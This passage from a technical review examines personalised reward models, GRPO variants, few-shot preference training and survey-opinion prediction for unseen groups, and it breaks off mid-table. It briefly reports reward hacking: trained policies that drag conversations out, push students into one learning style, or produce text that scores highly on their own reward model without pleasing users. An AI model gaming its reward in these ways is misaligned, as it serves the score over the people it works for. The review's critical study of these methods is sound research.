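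Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*) trained models on data from 1,232 participants, with an average of 22 answer pairs each. They then adapted the models to 139 new participants, who had an average of 14.5 pairs each, and kept some of those pairs for testing. To save computing time, they used only one test pair per person for their main results, and they report results for all the test pairs in an appendix.

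| Reward model | Cai and colleagues, unseen half | Rezk and colleagues, one pair per person | Rezk and colleagues, all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 64.2% | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Shared, second version | Not tested | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| PReF | Not tested | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate model per user | Not tested | 52.8% | 49.7% |
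| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the tests by Rezk and colleagues, the shared reward model beat every personalised one, scoring 77.9% against 74.3% for the best of them. That lead comes from only five answer pairs out of 139, and it shrinks to 1.8 points on all the test pairs. A second shared model, which averages its score over every word fragment of the answer instead of taking it from the last one, did worse than several personalised models. How the shared model computes its score thus made more difference than whether the reward was personal.

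Meta Reward Modeling is the only system in the table to beat the shared model, and only by 0.7 points. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2%, but with a newer underlying reward model than most of the competing systems had. The gain depends on the trained starting point. With an ordinary starting point, fitting personal weights to a dozen or so choices gave 63.1% accuracy on unseen users, which is below the shared model.

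Accuracy was almost the same for seen and unseen people, at 64.8% and 64.9%. This does not necessarily mean that the personalisation generalises well, because the shared model shows no gap either, and a system that learns very little about individuals would lose little accuracy on new people.

Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of unseen users for whom each system did worst. Meta Reward Modeling was right 37.9% of the time for its worst tenth, compared with 36.1% without its trained starting point. These figures are below 50% mostly because of bad luck, rather than because the system gets these users' tastes backwards. If every user had 12 test pairs and the system's true accuracy were 65% for all of them, the worst tenth would still average about 40%.

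### Why the results disagree

The two studies on PRISM largely agree. In both, the shared model scores about 64%, and no personalised model beats it by more than about one percentage point. These results conflict with the large gains found in simulations.

Shenfeld and colleagues report large gains for PReF on an altered version of PRISM. Their method needs many people to judge the same answer pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do, so they had a language model role-play the participants. Rezk and colleagues examined the resulting data and found 1,809 answer pairs, each with judgements for exactly 50 simulated users, or 90,450 judgements in total. The real conversations gave them about 27,000 training examples, with no systematic overlap in the pairs that different users judged. Such data give much less information to the decomposition that PReF starts from. Human judgements are also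 noisier than those of a language model following a profile.

The number of choices per user may also matter. Rezk and colleagues' TL;DR data had 31 new users with 100 choices each. On it, PAL (87.0%) and LoRe (82.6%) clearly beat the shared model (73.7%), but VPL (68.7%) and PReF (65.3%) scored below it. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this data as binary and stylistic, and PAL's high score also suggests that the labels are much cleaner than ordinary annotators' votes. In the version of TL;DR that Cai and colleagues used, with 50 choices for each unseen user, the shared model scored 67.8% and LoRe 68.6%.

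Results on a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, seem to confirm the failure on PRISM, but they are less relevant because the task involves little personal taste. In this dataset, which Rezk and colleagues built, the system has to pick a researcher's title for a paper over the title of a different paper on a similar subject. Anybody who has read the abstract can usually tell which title belongs to it. The shared model scored 85.0%, and the best personalised model only matched it.

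Some of the difference may come from how the researchers rebuilt each other's systems. Rezk and colleagues changed PReF to score a single answer, and they left out a component that ties one version of LoRe to an existing reward model. They also say LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its published results on PRISM because its developers made an error in preparing the data. Rezk and colleagues' reward models have half a billion parameters, while those of Cai and colleagues build on a model with 8 billion, yet the shared models score about the same.

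Kang suggests that conflicting results like these may depend on whether the users are diverse enough. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, so a lack of diversity seems an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible that each person made too few choices, since five or six conversations may not be enough to reveal how people differ. The participants also wrote their own prompts, whose tone and subject may give a shared model some information about them.

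None of these tests held out a country or a community; the new users came from the same population as the training users. This makes the small gains on PRISM more discouraging, because a system that barely improves on a shared model for randomly chosen new users has learned little about individual preferences that could carry over to a new group.

### Personalized RewardBench

A benchmark could separate taste from general quality if its answers were equally good and differed only in how well they matched what a particular person wanted. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions on art, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a dataset that records which points each person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two answers to each question, one that covered those points and one that avoided them.

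Human raters scored both answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the person's points, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred answers scored 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The rejected answers are good on these last three measures but consistently a little worse, so a reward model can often pick the preferred answer without any information about the person.

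For their main results, Ma and colleagues tested models without giving them the user's profile. The highest score on any subject was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But no model could have tailored its judgement to people it had no information about, so the scores mainly show how well a model can do by relying on general quality and common preferences.

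Ma and colleagues also tested personalised reward models trained on other people's votes. VPL and GPO scored between 58% and 68%, PAL scored near chance, and a shared model with the same training scored between 58% and 61%. The benchmark has only one question per person, so they had to modify systems that normally learn from several choices.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues did supply a profile, made up of ten of the person's past questions. Adding these directly to the reward model's input lowered its accuracy. They then trained another model to predict from the past questions which points the person would want covered, and gave the reward model those predictions instead. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile. For a personalised system, that increase is more informative than the overall score.

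## Training a model's behaviour on personal rewards

A personalised reward model only scores answers. To give Marta shorter replies, the developer must use these scores to change what the policy writes, and this may fail even if the scores are accurate. The available methods differ in the resources they need for each user and in how they handle users who join after training.

### From scores to answers

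The most direct method is to run reinforcement learning separately for each user. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the user's reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This produces a private adapter for each user, but training it takes much more compute than training one of OPPU's, because the policy has to generate the answers it trains on. With 500 prompts and eight answers to each, one pass requires 4,000 answers per user, or four billion for a million users. Rezk and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for realistic populations.

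A developer can instead train one policy for everybody and put information about the user in its prompt. The reward during training depends on whose information the prompt contains, so the policy learns to write differently for different people. Preference optimisation methods such as DPO can train the same kind of policy from users' recorded choices. Either way, the developer doesn't need to run training again for each new user.

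It is also possible to leave the policy alone and apply the reward while it writes. In the version of guided decoding that Rezk and colleagues tested, the system looks at the likeliest next tokens (words or word fragments) and picks the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | text so far) + λ × r_u(text so far, v)

where π is the policy's probability and λ sets how much user u's reward counts. Suppose the policy gives "however" a probability of 0.4 and "so" a probability of 0.2. Their logarithms differ by 0.69, so with λ = 1 the system writes "so" only if the user's reward for it is more than 0.69 higher. With ten candidates for each token, an answer of 300 tokens takes 3,000 reward scores. Choosing among finished answers takes only one score for each, but the policy must write several answers to every question.

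| Method | Cost for each new user | Cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | A fitted reward, a reinforcement learning run and a stored adapter | Loading the adapter |
| Shared policy that reads about the user | A profile or a few choices | A longer prompt |
| Guided decoding | A fitted reward | A reward score for every candidate token |
| Choosing among finished answers | A fitted reward | Several answers, with a score for each |

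### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for training on mathematics. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers.
2. A reward model, or an automatic check, gives each answer a reward R_i.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer is than the others in its group:

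A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it applies the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO compares the answers with each other, so the developer doesn't need a second network to predict how good an answer should be.

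### P-GRPO and preference clusters

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO favours dominant tastes. Their variant, P-GRPO, sorts users into preference clusters and compares each reward with the cluster's history instead of the current group:

A_i = (R_i − μ_p) / (σ_p + ε)

Here μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards that answers for cluster p have received so far in training. Suppose four answers to Joel's question receive rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and past rewards in his cluster have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

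| Reward | GRPO advantage | P-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.34 | 2.0 |
| 0.52 | −0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.54 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 0.56 | 1.34 | 2.6 |

(The published algorithm adds each new reward to the running statistics before it uses them. After 100 past rewards, this lowers the first P-GRPO value from 2.0 to about 1.95, and after a long history it makes almost no difference.)

GRPO discourages the two weaker answers, while P-GRPO encourages all four because they are all good by the cluster's standards. Wang and colleagues show that the two advantages have a simple relation, which for these numbers is

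P-GRPO advantage = 0.224 × GRPO advantage + 2.3

The added 2.3 cancels out on average over many samples, because every answer to a prompt receives the same push and the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. The multiplier has a more lasting effect. If the answers to another of Joel's questions earned 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, GRPO would give them the same advantages as before, although the differences between the rewards are ten times larger. P-GRPO would give them −2, 0, 2 and 4, so it learns more from prompts where the choice of answer makes a real difference to the user.

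P-GRPO is a sensible change, but it doesn't fit its stated motive very well. All the answers in a GRPO group respond to one prompt for one user, so GRPO never compares Marta's rewards with Joel's. Wang and colleagues illustrate the supposed bias with three clusters whose answers pass a test 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage is about 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle cluster has the most influence. But the P-GRPO formula gives the same three numbers when each cluster's own mean and standard deviation are used. P-GRPO does help in this example when every answer in a group fails, which happens 66% of the time in the hardest cluster with four answers per group. The model learns nothing from that group under GRPO, while P-GRPO gives each answer an advantage of −0.33.

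Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO on predicting which of several films a user watched next, with ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 75.7% of the time after P-GRPO and 71.9% after GRPO. In another comparison on the same task, P-GRPO scored 65.8% and GRPO 63.8%. P-GRPO's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.0% with a single cluster for everyone and to 72.0% with users assigned to clusters at random, so most of the gain depends on meaningful clusters. VPL, the system that infers a vector for each user, scored 75.3%, but its accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between its best and worst clusters, compared with 11 for P-GRPO. The gain over GRPO was statistically significant across test questions, but the significance test doesn't cover variation between training runs.

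On two writing tasks, language-model judges compared the outputs of the two algorithms and preferred P-GRPO's in every cluster. Across two judges and three versions of the instructions, P-GRPO won 67% to 75% of comparisons on book reviews and 50% to 56% on descriptions of the next song a listener would play. But the clusters in the book data are star ratings, so they group reviews rather than people, and a reader who loves one novel and hates another belongs to two clusters. The book results are therefore weak evidence about personal taste, and the song results are close to chance.

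These win rates cover only the clusters used in training. The experiments didn't include a test on a new group, though leaving one of the ten film or music clusters out of training would have been a simple one.

### A reward for finding out about the user

P-GRPO assumes that the developer already knows something about the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train a policy to find out during the conversation. After each turn, a separate frozen model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type of user. The policy earns a bonus equal to the increase in the probability of the user's true type:

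bonus = p_after(true type) − p_before(true type)

Suppose there are two types of student. A teaching chatbot asks Marta how she likes to learn, and her reply raises the probability of her true type from 0.5 to 0.9, so the bonus is 0.4. If the next turn raises the probability to 0.95, the bonus is only 0.05, so further questions soon add little reward. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the accuracy itself at every turn. This gave about as much reward for the tenth turn as for the second, so the policy learned to drag conversations out.

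They cite a theorem that bonuses of the first kind don't change which policy is best and only make it easier to find. This needs a qualification for conversations that end, because the bonuses then add up to the final probability minus the initial one. Unless the developer cancels the final value, the policy gets extra reward for having identified the user well by the end, even if that knowledge never improved the lesson.

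The experiment used simulated students with one of two learning styles, such as a preference for hands-on activities. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting conversations with those of a policy trained without any bonus:

| Bonus | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in log probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy at every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

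The simplest bonus improved personalisation but made the conversation worse, while the logarithmic version did better on both. A bonus for certainty, whether or not the guess was correct, had the worse side effect of training a policy that pushed students to fit one type. It kept steering a student who had asked for stories towards hands-on activities.

This approach is attractive for new users because it needs no history and only a turn or two of questions. But training requires knowing each user's true type, and the test students belonged to the same two types as the training students. A student who learns best from worked examples would still look like a mixture of those two types. Wan and colleagues also built a more realistic task, in which a chatbot recommends exercise to people described by 20 attributes, but the only success rate they report for it is 88%, for a scripted agent.

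### Training a policy on P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes out its reasoning instead of only producing a single number. It takes three of a user's past choices, describes the user, lists weighted criteria for the current question, and scores the candidate answers against them. The criteria can change with the subject. For one PRISM participant, helpfulness had a weight of 30 in both of two examples, but openness to philosophical discussion was a criterion only in the example about moral responsibility.

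The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM correctly predicted 72.7% of choices in a filtered set of Chatbot Arena votes and 65.3% in a filtered version of PRISM. A shared reward model scored 67.2% and 63.3%, so the gain on PRISM is again small. Three past choices from a user were enough, but with only one, accuracy on the Arena data fell to 59.8%, well below the shared model's.

Zhang and colleagues then averaged several evaluations of each answer, some using the user's own preferences and some using those of similar users. Combining 16 of the user's own with 8 from similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. Increasing the number of similar users to 16 lowered it to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than a single evaluation. With the 8 similar users alone, accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%, so similar users' preferences can supplement the user's own but are a poor replacement for them.

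To test whether these scores improve behaviour, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Arena data with GRPO and with DPO. P-GenRM scored the model's own answers for GRPO and labelled the preferred answer in each pair for DPO. At test time, every model's prompt included the user's past preferences, and three language models rated how well its answers were personalised, from 1 to 5.

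| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.95 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 3.16 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 3.21 |
| Llama, 8 billion, DPO with P-GenRM | 3.32 |
| Llama, 8 billion, GRPO with P-GenRM | 3.35 |

The untrained models also saw the user's preferences, so the gain of 0.4 points is an improvement on prompting alone. It also puts the small model ahead of two much larger ones. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include a policy trained on a shared reward in the comparison. Any further training on answers that judges tend to like might have raised the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using personal rewards. Their narrow confidence intervals come from repeating the evaluation five times, not from repeating the training. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether the policy's training data included the test users.

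Generating a written evaluation for every practice answer is slow. Scoring the Arena test set on eight A100 graphics processors took 14 minutes with one evaluation per item. Using 24 evaluations per item increased the time to only 23 minutes, because the processors can generate many evaluations at once. The evaluations mainly slow down training, since the finished policy doesn't need the reward model.

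### FSPO: training on invented users

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), by Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, does without a separate reward model altogether. Each training example has two parts. The first is a handful of one user's choices, which go into the prompt. The second is a new question with two answers, one of which the same user preferred. Training minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

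where h measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, on a logarithmic scale. DPO always rewards a larger h, while this loss, from a method called IPO, aims for a fixed value. Because the examples come from many users who disagree, the model can do well only by working out from the choices in the prompt what this particular user wants.

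FSPO combines shared training with in-context personalisation, so the finished model has no parameters specific to any one user. Joel makes eight choices, which go into his prompt every time he asks something. One training run took eight hours on eight A100 processors, regardless of how many users the model would serve. Eight choices between pairs of 250-word answers add about 4,000 words to each prompt, although a stored summary of the user could replace some of that text.

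No large collection of real people's choices on everyday questions existed, so Singh and colleagues invented 1,500 people, 30 for each of 50 combinations of age, location and gender. They collected varied answers by asking language models to reply from different points of view, and GPT-4o then judged which answer each invented person would prefer. At first, many descriptions were too vague for GPT-4o to decide. When a description didn't cover a topic such as food, the system picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description, so that later choices would be consistent with it. This made the simulated users far more predictable and gave them tastes that didn't follow from their demographics.

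The table shows win rates against the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-4o. Neither the invented users nor the questions appeared in training.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Eight choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO without information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| The user's true description in the prompt | 90.9% |

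Ordinary IPO, which treats all users alike, achieves about two thirds of FSPO's improvement over the untrained model. In a separate experiment, FSPO with four choices instead of eight won 72.1% of the time, no more than ordinary IPO. The most useful addition was having the model describe the user before answering. Singh and colleagues trained this step by rewarding descriptions that were close to the true one, which is possible only with invented users.

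In a test on film and book reviews, the training users had preferences about either length or sentiment, and the new users combined the two, for example by wanting reviews that were both long and negative. FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the training types and 73.6% for the combinations. With prompting alone, the win rate fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

To test FSPO on real people, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants online. Each made choices on nine questions and then compared answers to eleven more, without knowing which system had written them. They preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the untrained model's, and 72.3% of the time over those of a model finetuned on the same varied answers. These figures are a success for training on invented users, and are close to the 67% that PReF achieved with its 28 volunteers.

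None of the 50 participants had contributed to training, but they weren't a new group. Singh and colleagues recruited them evenly across genders and continents to match the traits of the invented users, and chose questions to suit their demographics. The study also didn't compare the personalised answers with answers from ordinary IPO or answers based on another participant's choices, either of which would have isolated the effect of personalisation. On invented users, ordinary IPO beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time, so the 68.2% win rate among real people could in principle come from generally better answers. The significance test treated every vote as independent, although each person cast several.

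Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 61.7% for ordinary IPO. Other personalised systems reach only about 65% on this dataset. FSPO's much higher score may be because PRISM's participants often scored several answers to the same prompt, so some pairs share answers. If the model's prompt shows that a participant preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer that they prefer A to C. The description of the test doesn't rule this out, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

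### Unseen behaviour in simulated control

A new user may want something that no training user wanted, as Ines did with her metric units. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) test this case directly in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, using simulated cars and robots rather than text. For example, one user might want a robot arm to reach for the left target, and another might want it to reach for the right.

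Their system, P3L, converts each recording of behaviour into a vector. For every pair of recordings that somebody compared, it subtracts the rejected vector from the preferred one. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user makes 30 choices, which determine a weight for each direction, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the weighted sum. P3L has two versions, only one of which uses information about which choices came from the same person.

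For the test on unseen behaviour, Kalra and colleagues left out users with a particular goal and then adapted the system to one of them:

| Task and measure | VPL | P3L with user IDs | P3L without user IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: choices predicted | 42.7% | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| Driving: reward earned by the policy | −5.3 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Robot arm: choices predicted | 42.3% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Robot arm: reward earned by the policy | 19.6 | 32.6 | 22.7 |

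On the robot arm, P3L clearly learned to serve users whose goal was missing from training. The driving scores varied so much between runs that the differences are uncertain. The success on the arm is plausible because the version without IDs learns its vectors from the recordings themselves, so the vectors can capture where the arm went even if no training user wanted it to go there. A reward model for text could work the same way if its features described answers in general, including their units, instead of only what past users cared about. But an arm with four targets can vary in far fewer ways than a written answer, and each simulated user wanted exactly one thing. P3L also trains a new policy for every user, which is the method that takes the most compute for a language model.

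Kalra and colleagues' other results show that more accurate rewards don't always produce better behaviour. In a simulated kitchen with two possible chores, P3L without IDs predicted 90% of users' choices, but its policies completed the preferred chore only 33% of the time. VPL's predictions were no better than chance, and its policies succeeded 36% of the time. All of these users' goals appeared in training, so unfamiliar tastes can't explain the low success rates.

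### Accurate rewards and poor guidance

Rezk and colleagues looked for the same gap in text. They adapted personalised reward models to new users, used them for guided decoding, and measured "policy accuracy", the share of answer pairs in which the answer the user preferred has the higher combined score. The combined score is the policy's log probability plus the user's reward.

On TL;DR, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to its policy accuracy. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the size of the policy. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the system with the more accurate reward model also has the higher policy accuracy in 54% of randomly chosen pairs, and a tau of 0.31 means it does in about 66%. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

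With the largest policy on TL;DR, LoRe reached a policy accuracy of 81%, but every other guided system scored below the 64.6% that the policy reached without a reward. Part of that shortfall may be because Rezk and colleagues average the unguided policy's log probabilities over the length of an answer but add up the guided scores, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

Their test of what the policies write doesn't have this problem. The policies wrote titles for research papers for 126 new users in Pref-LaMP. The table gives the titles' ROUGE-1 scores, out of 100, against the researchers' own titles. The last two columns show results with eight of the user's past examples in the prompt and no reward model.

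| Policy size (parameters) | No personalisation | Shared reward | Best personal reward | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Personalising the reward made almost no difference at any model size. Putting examples in the prompt hurt the smallest model but beat the best reward by 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters. Since today's products use much larger models, the trend favours examples. The 2.9-point lead is harder to interpret, because the retrieved examples come from papers on similar subjects and can supply technical words for a new title as well as show the researcher's style.

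Reward accuracy did not help in choosing a system here either. At 7 billion parameters, a version of LoRe with 85% reward accuracy produced titles that scored 41.1, while another with 66% accuracy scored 46.0.

Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to score the answers it had guided against unguided ones. The shared reward model scored the guided answers higher in 99.9% of cases, although they were only half a point better on ROUGE-1. Another reward model, GenARM, scored its guided answers higher in 99.8% of cases, although they were slightly worse on ROUGE-1. A system can always find text that its reward model scores highly, so a high score from that model is not evidence that a person would like the text.

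### Whether the failure extends to trained policies

This test used guided decoding rather than trained policies, which somewhat limits what it shows about training on personal rewards. In guided decoding, a reward model trained on complete answers has to score unfinished ones, which Rezk and colleagues acknowledge is a known source of error. In GRPO, it scores only complete answers. Rezk and colleagues point out that GenARM, which was trained to score individual tokens, did no better. But GenARM's reward is shared across users, so its result can't show how a personal reward trained that way would perform.

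Their only trained policy was P-DPO, the DPO version of Li and colleagues' system. It had a policy accuracy of 77.6%, but its titles scored 40.7, barely above the 40.3 of the smallest unpersonalised model. The results list identical scores for P-DPO at all four model sizes, so they probably come from a single small model, which isn't enough to settle the question.

Errors in a reward may do more harm when a model is trained on it than when it only guides decoding. Guided decoding can choose only among tokens that are already likely under the policy, while reinforcement learning can gradually shift the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty for diverging from the starting model limits this shift but doesn't correct the reward.

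Results from FSPO and P-GenRM suggest that training can add something to examples in the prompt. On invented users, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 63.2% for the same choices without training. P-GenRM's policies improved on a model given the same preferences. But language models were the judges in both cases, and GPT-4o had also supplied the preferences on which FSPO trained. When real people judged, FSPO's win rate over the untrained model fell to 68.2%. They did not compare FSPO with the same model given their choices as examples in the prompt, so its advantage over prompting is untested on real users.

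## Predicting the opinions of groups absent from training

None of the tests on real people so far excluded a whole country or community from training. Opinion surveys make this possible because their groups are much larger. The task is narrower than personalising a chatbot. A language model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer.

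### Measuring the error

The usual error measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how much of the predicted distribution has to move, and how far, to match the real one. Suppose a survey asks how likely a recession is, and two models predict the answers:

| | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Prediction A | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
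| Prediction B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Correcting prediction A means moving 30% of people by one step, a distance of 0.3, while correcting prediction B means moving 30% by two steps, a distance of 0.6. Dividing by three, the number of steps between the ends of the scale, gives 0.1 and 0.2. Both predictions get the most popular answer wrong, so a measure based only on that answer would give them the same score.

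For N ordered options, the formula is

distance = Σ |F_survey(i) − F_model(i)| / (N − 1)

where F(i) is the share of people who choose option i or an earlier one.

### SubPOP

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions with about 70,000 answer distributions, each showing how one group answered one question. The 3,229 training questions come from the same Pew panel as OpinionQA, but from different rounds. The other 133 are for testing only and come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Each of the 22 training groups is defined by one trait, such as a region, an income bracket, a party or a religion.

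The researchers trained a single LoRA adapter for all the groups, with the same shape as one of OPPU's private adapters. The prompt identifies the group through its answer to a background question, such as which part of the country the respondent lives in. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the survey's distribution to the model's:

loss = average over groups and questions of Σ p_survey(a) × log(p_survey(a) / p_model(a))

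The sum is over the answer options a. The loss is highest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. The loss ignores the order of the options, so predictions A and B above both have a loss of 0.32. This hardly matters in practice, because Suh and colleagues got similar distances when they trained on the Wasserstein distance itself.

On OpinionQA's questions, finetuning reduced the average distance from 0.173 to 0.106 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.138 to 0.094 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178, so the untrained Llama 2 was barely better than a uniform guess. (The published formula leaves out the division by N − 1, but distances this small imply that the researchers applied it.)

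Even a perfect model would not score zero, because a survey reaches only a sample of each group. Suh and colleagues estimated this floor by repeatedly redrawing respondents from the same group and comparing the results with the original sample. They then calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and the floor finetuning closed:

gap closed = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before − floor)

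SubPOP's training data contain no age groups. For people aged 65 and over, finetuning reduced Llama 2's distance from 0.195 to 0.115. The floor is 0.013, so finetuning closed 44% of the gap (0.080 of 0.182).

| Group | In training | Floor | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Yes | 0.019 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 52% |
| Hindus | Yes | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 39% |
| Aged 18–29 | No | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
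| Aged 65 and over | No | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| Very conservative | No | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55% |
| Orthodox Christians | No | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Race recorded as "Other" | No | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

On average, finetuning closed 46.7% of the gap for the 22 training groups, 44.7% for the four age groups and 43.1% for all 23 groups absent from training, so it helped the absent groups almost as much as the training groups.

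The remaining errors are large for all groups, though. A distance of 0.115 on a four-option question is equivalent to placing about a third of the group one option away from their real answers. On a yes-or-no question, it is an error of 11.5 percentage points, which is enough to predict the wrong majority on a close issue.

### Naming the wrong group

A model can improve by similar amounts on every group without learning how the groups differ. Suppose 60% of retired people and 50% of students support a policy, and an untrained model predicts 90% for both. A model that has learned only how Americans in general answer such questions might predict 55% for both. Its error would fall from 30 to 5 percentage points for retired people and from 40 to 5 for students, whether or not either group was in the training data.

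The chat version of Llama 2 shows how large such a general gain can be. Before finetuning, its distance was 0.308, much worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on a single letter such as A. Replacing its answers with uniform guesses would close 47% of the gap to the floor without any knowledge of people's opinions. The main experiments used the ordinary version of Llama 2, which had less of this fault but could still have improved by learning what most Americans think.

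To test whether the model uses the group named in the prompt, Suh and colleagues compared a target group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. If the name doesn't affect the predictions, the error is the same whichever group the prompt names. If it does, the error is smallest when the prompt names the target group and grows as the named group becomes less like the target.

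The finetuned model showed the second pattern. For education, the error increased with the difference in schooling between the named group and the target, as real disagreement does, although only two of the six education groups were in training. Age groups, none of which were in training, showed a similar pattern. The untrained model showed no such pattern. The check failed for people whose race the survey recorded as "Other", perhaps because their backgrounds are so varied.

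Finetuning on survey answers does not automatically make a model respond to a group's name. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finetuned a model on one group's answers to Pew's political questions. The model's score for being steerable to a stated group's position fell from 46% to 31%. SubPOP's training probably avoids this because the same question has different correct answers for different groups, so the model has to use the group's name to answer correctly.

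The check shows that the name matters, but Suh and colleagues don't report how much of the gain depends on it. Comparing the model's predictions with the national result for the same question would help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) builds this comparison into its model, which starts from the national distribution and learns only how each group departs from it. Predicting how the country as a whole answers therefore doesn't count in the model's favour. This method requires an existing national result for the question.

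*Necessary for What?* (2026) gave language models one real respondent's earlier answers along with another respondent's profile. Differences between groups in the models' predictions mostly followed the profile rather than the person who had given the answers. Even grouped by profile, the predictions reproduced only 36% of the real group differences in the Pew data.

SubPOP also has the leak described earlier from overlapping groups, since people over 65 contributed to its averages for regions, incomes and religions. The test questions differed from the training questions, but some panel members may have answered both sets. Some unseen groups also closely resemble training groups. People with an associate's degree fall between those who didn't finish high school and college graduates, and "very conservative" is a stronger form of "conservative".

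Llama 2's original training text also contains a lot about older Americans, and finetuning may mainly have taught the model to use that knowledge when answering surveys. Finetuning would help less with a community that people rarely write about. SubPOP is therefore good evidence that a model can predict opinions when a familiar population is divided in a new way, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a new population.

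*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) directly uses this kind of overlap by training a separate LoRA adapter for each demographic attribute and combining them. A version trained without these adapters had a Wasserstein distance 4.1 times as large on the World Values Survey. The design could in principle handle a new combination of attributes seen in training, but it would have no adapter for an attribute missing from training.

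### Countries absent from training

Holding out countries is a harder test because the training groups' averages include no one from those countries. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 150 questions and 46 countries from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey. They held out two sets of countries, eight in Africa and 11 with medium GDP. Nigeria and Morocco were in both sets. Like Suh's team, they used LoRA and the Kullback-Leibler loss.

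They also ran a scored version of the wrong-group check, replacing the country in each prompt with a random one. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average, so identical distributions score 1.

| Test | Untrained, right country | Finetuned, random country | Finetuned, right country |
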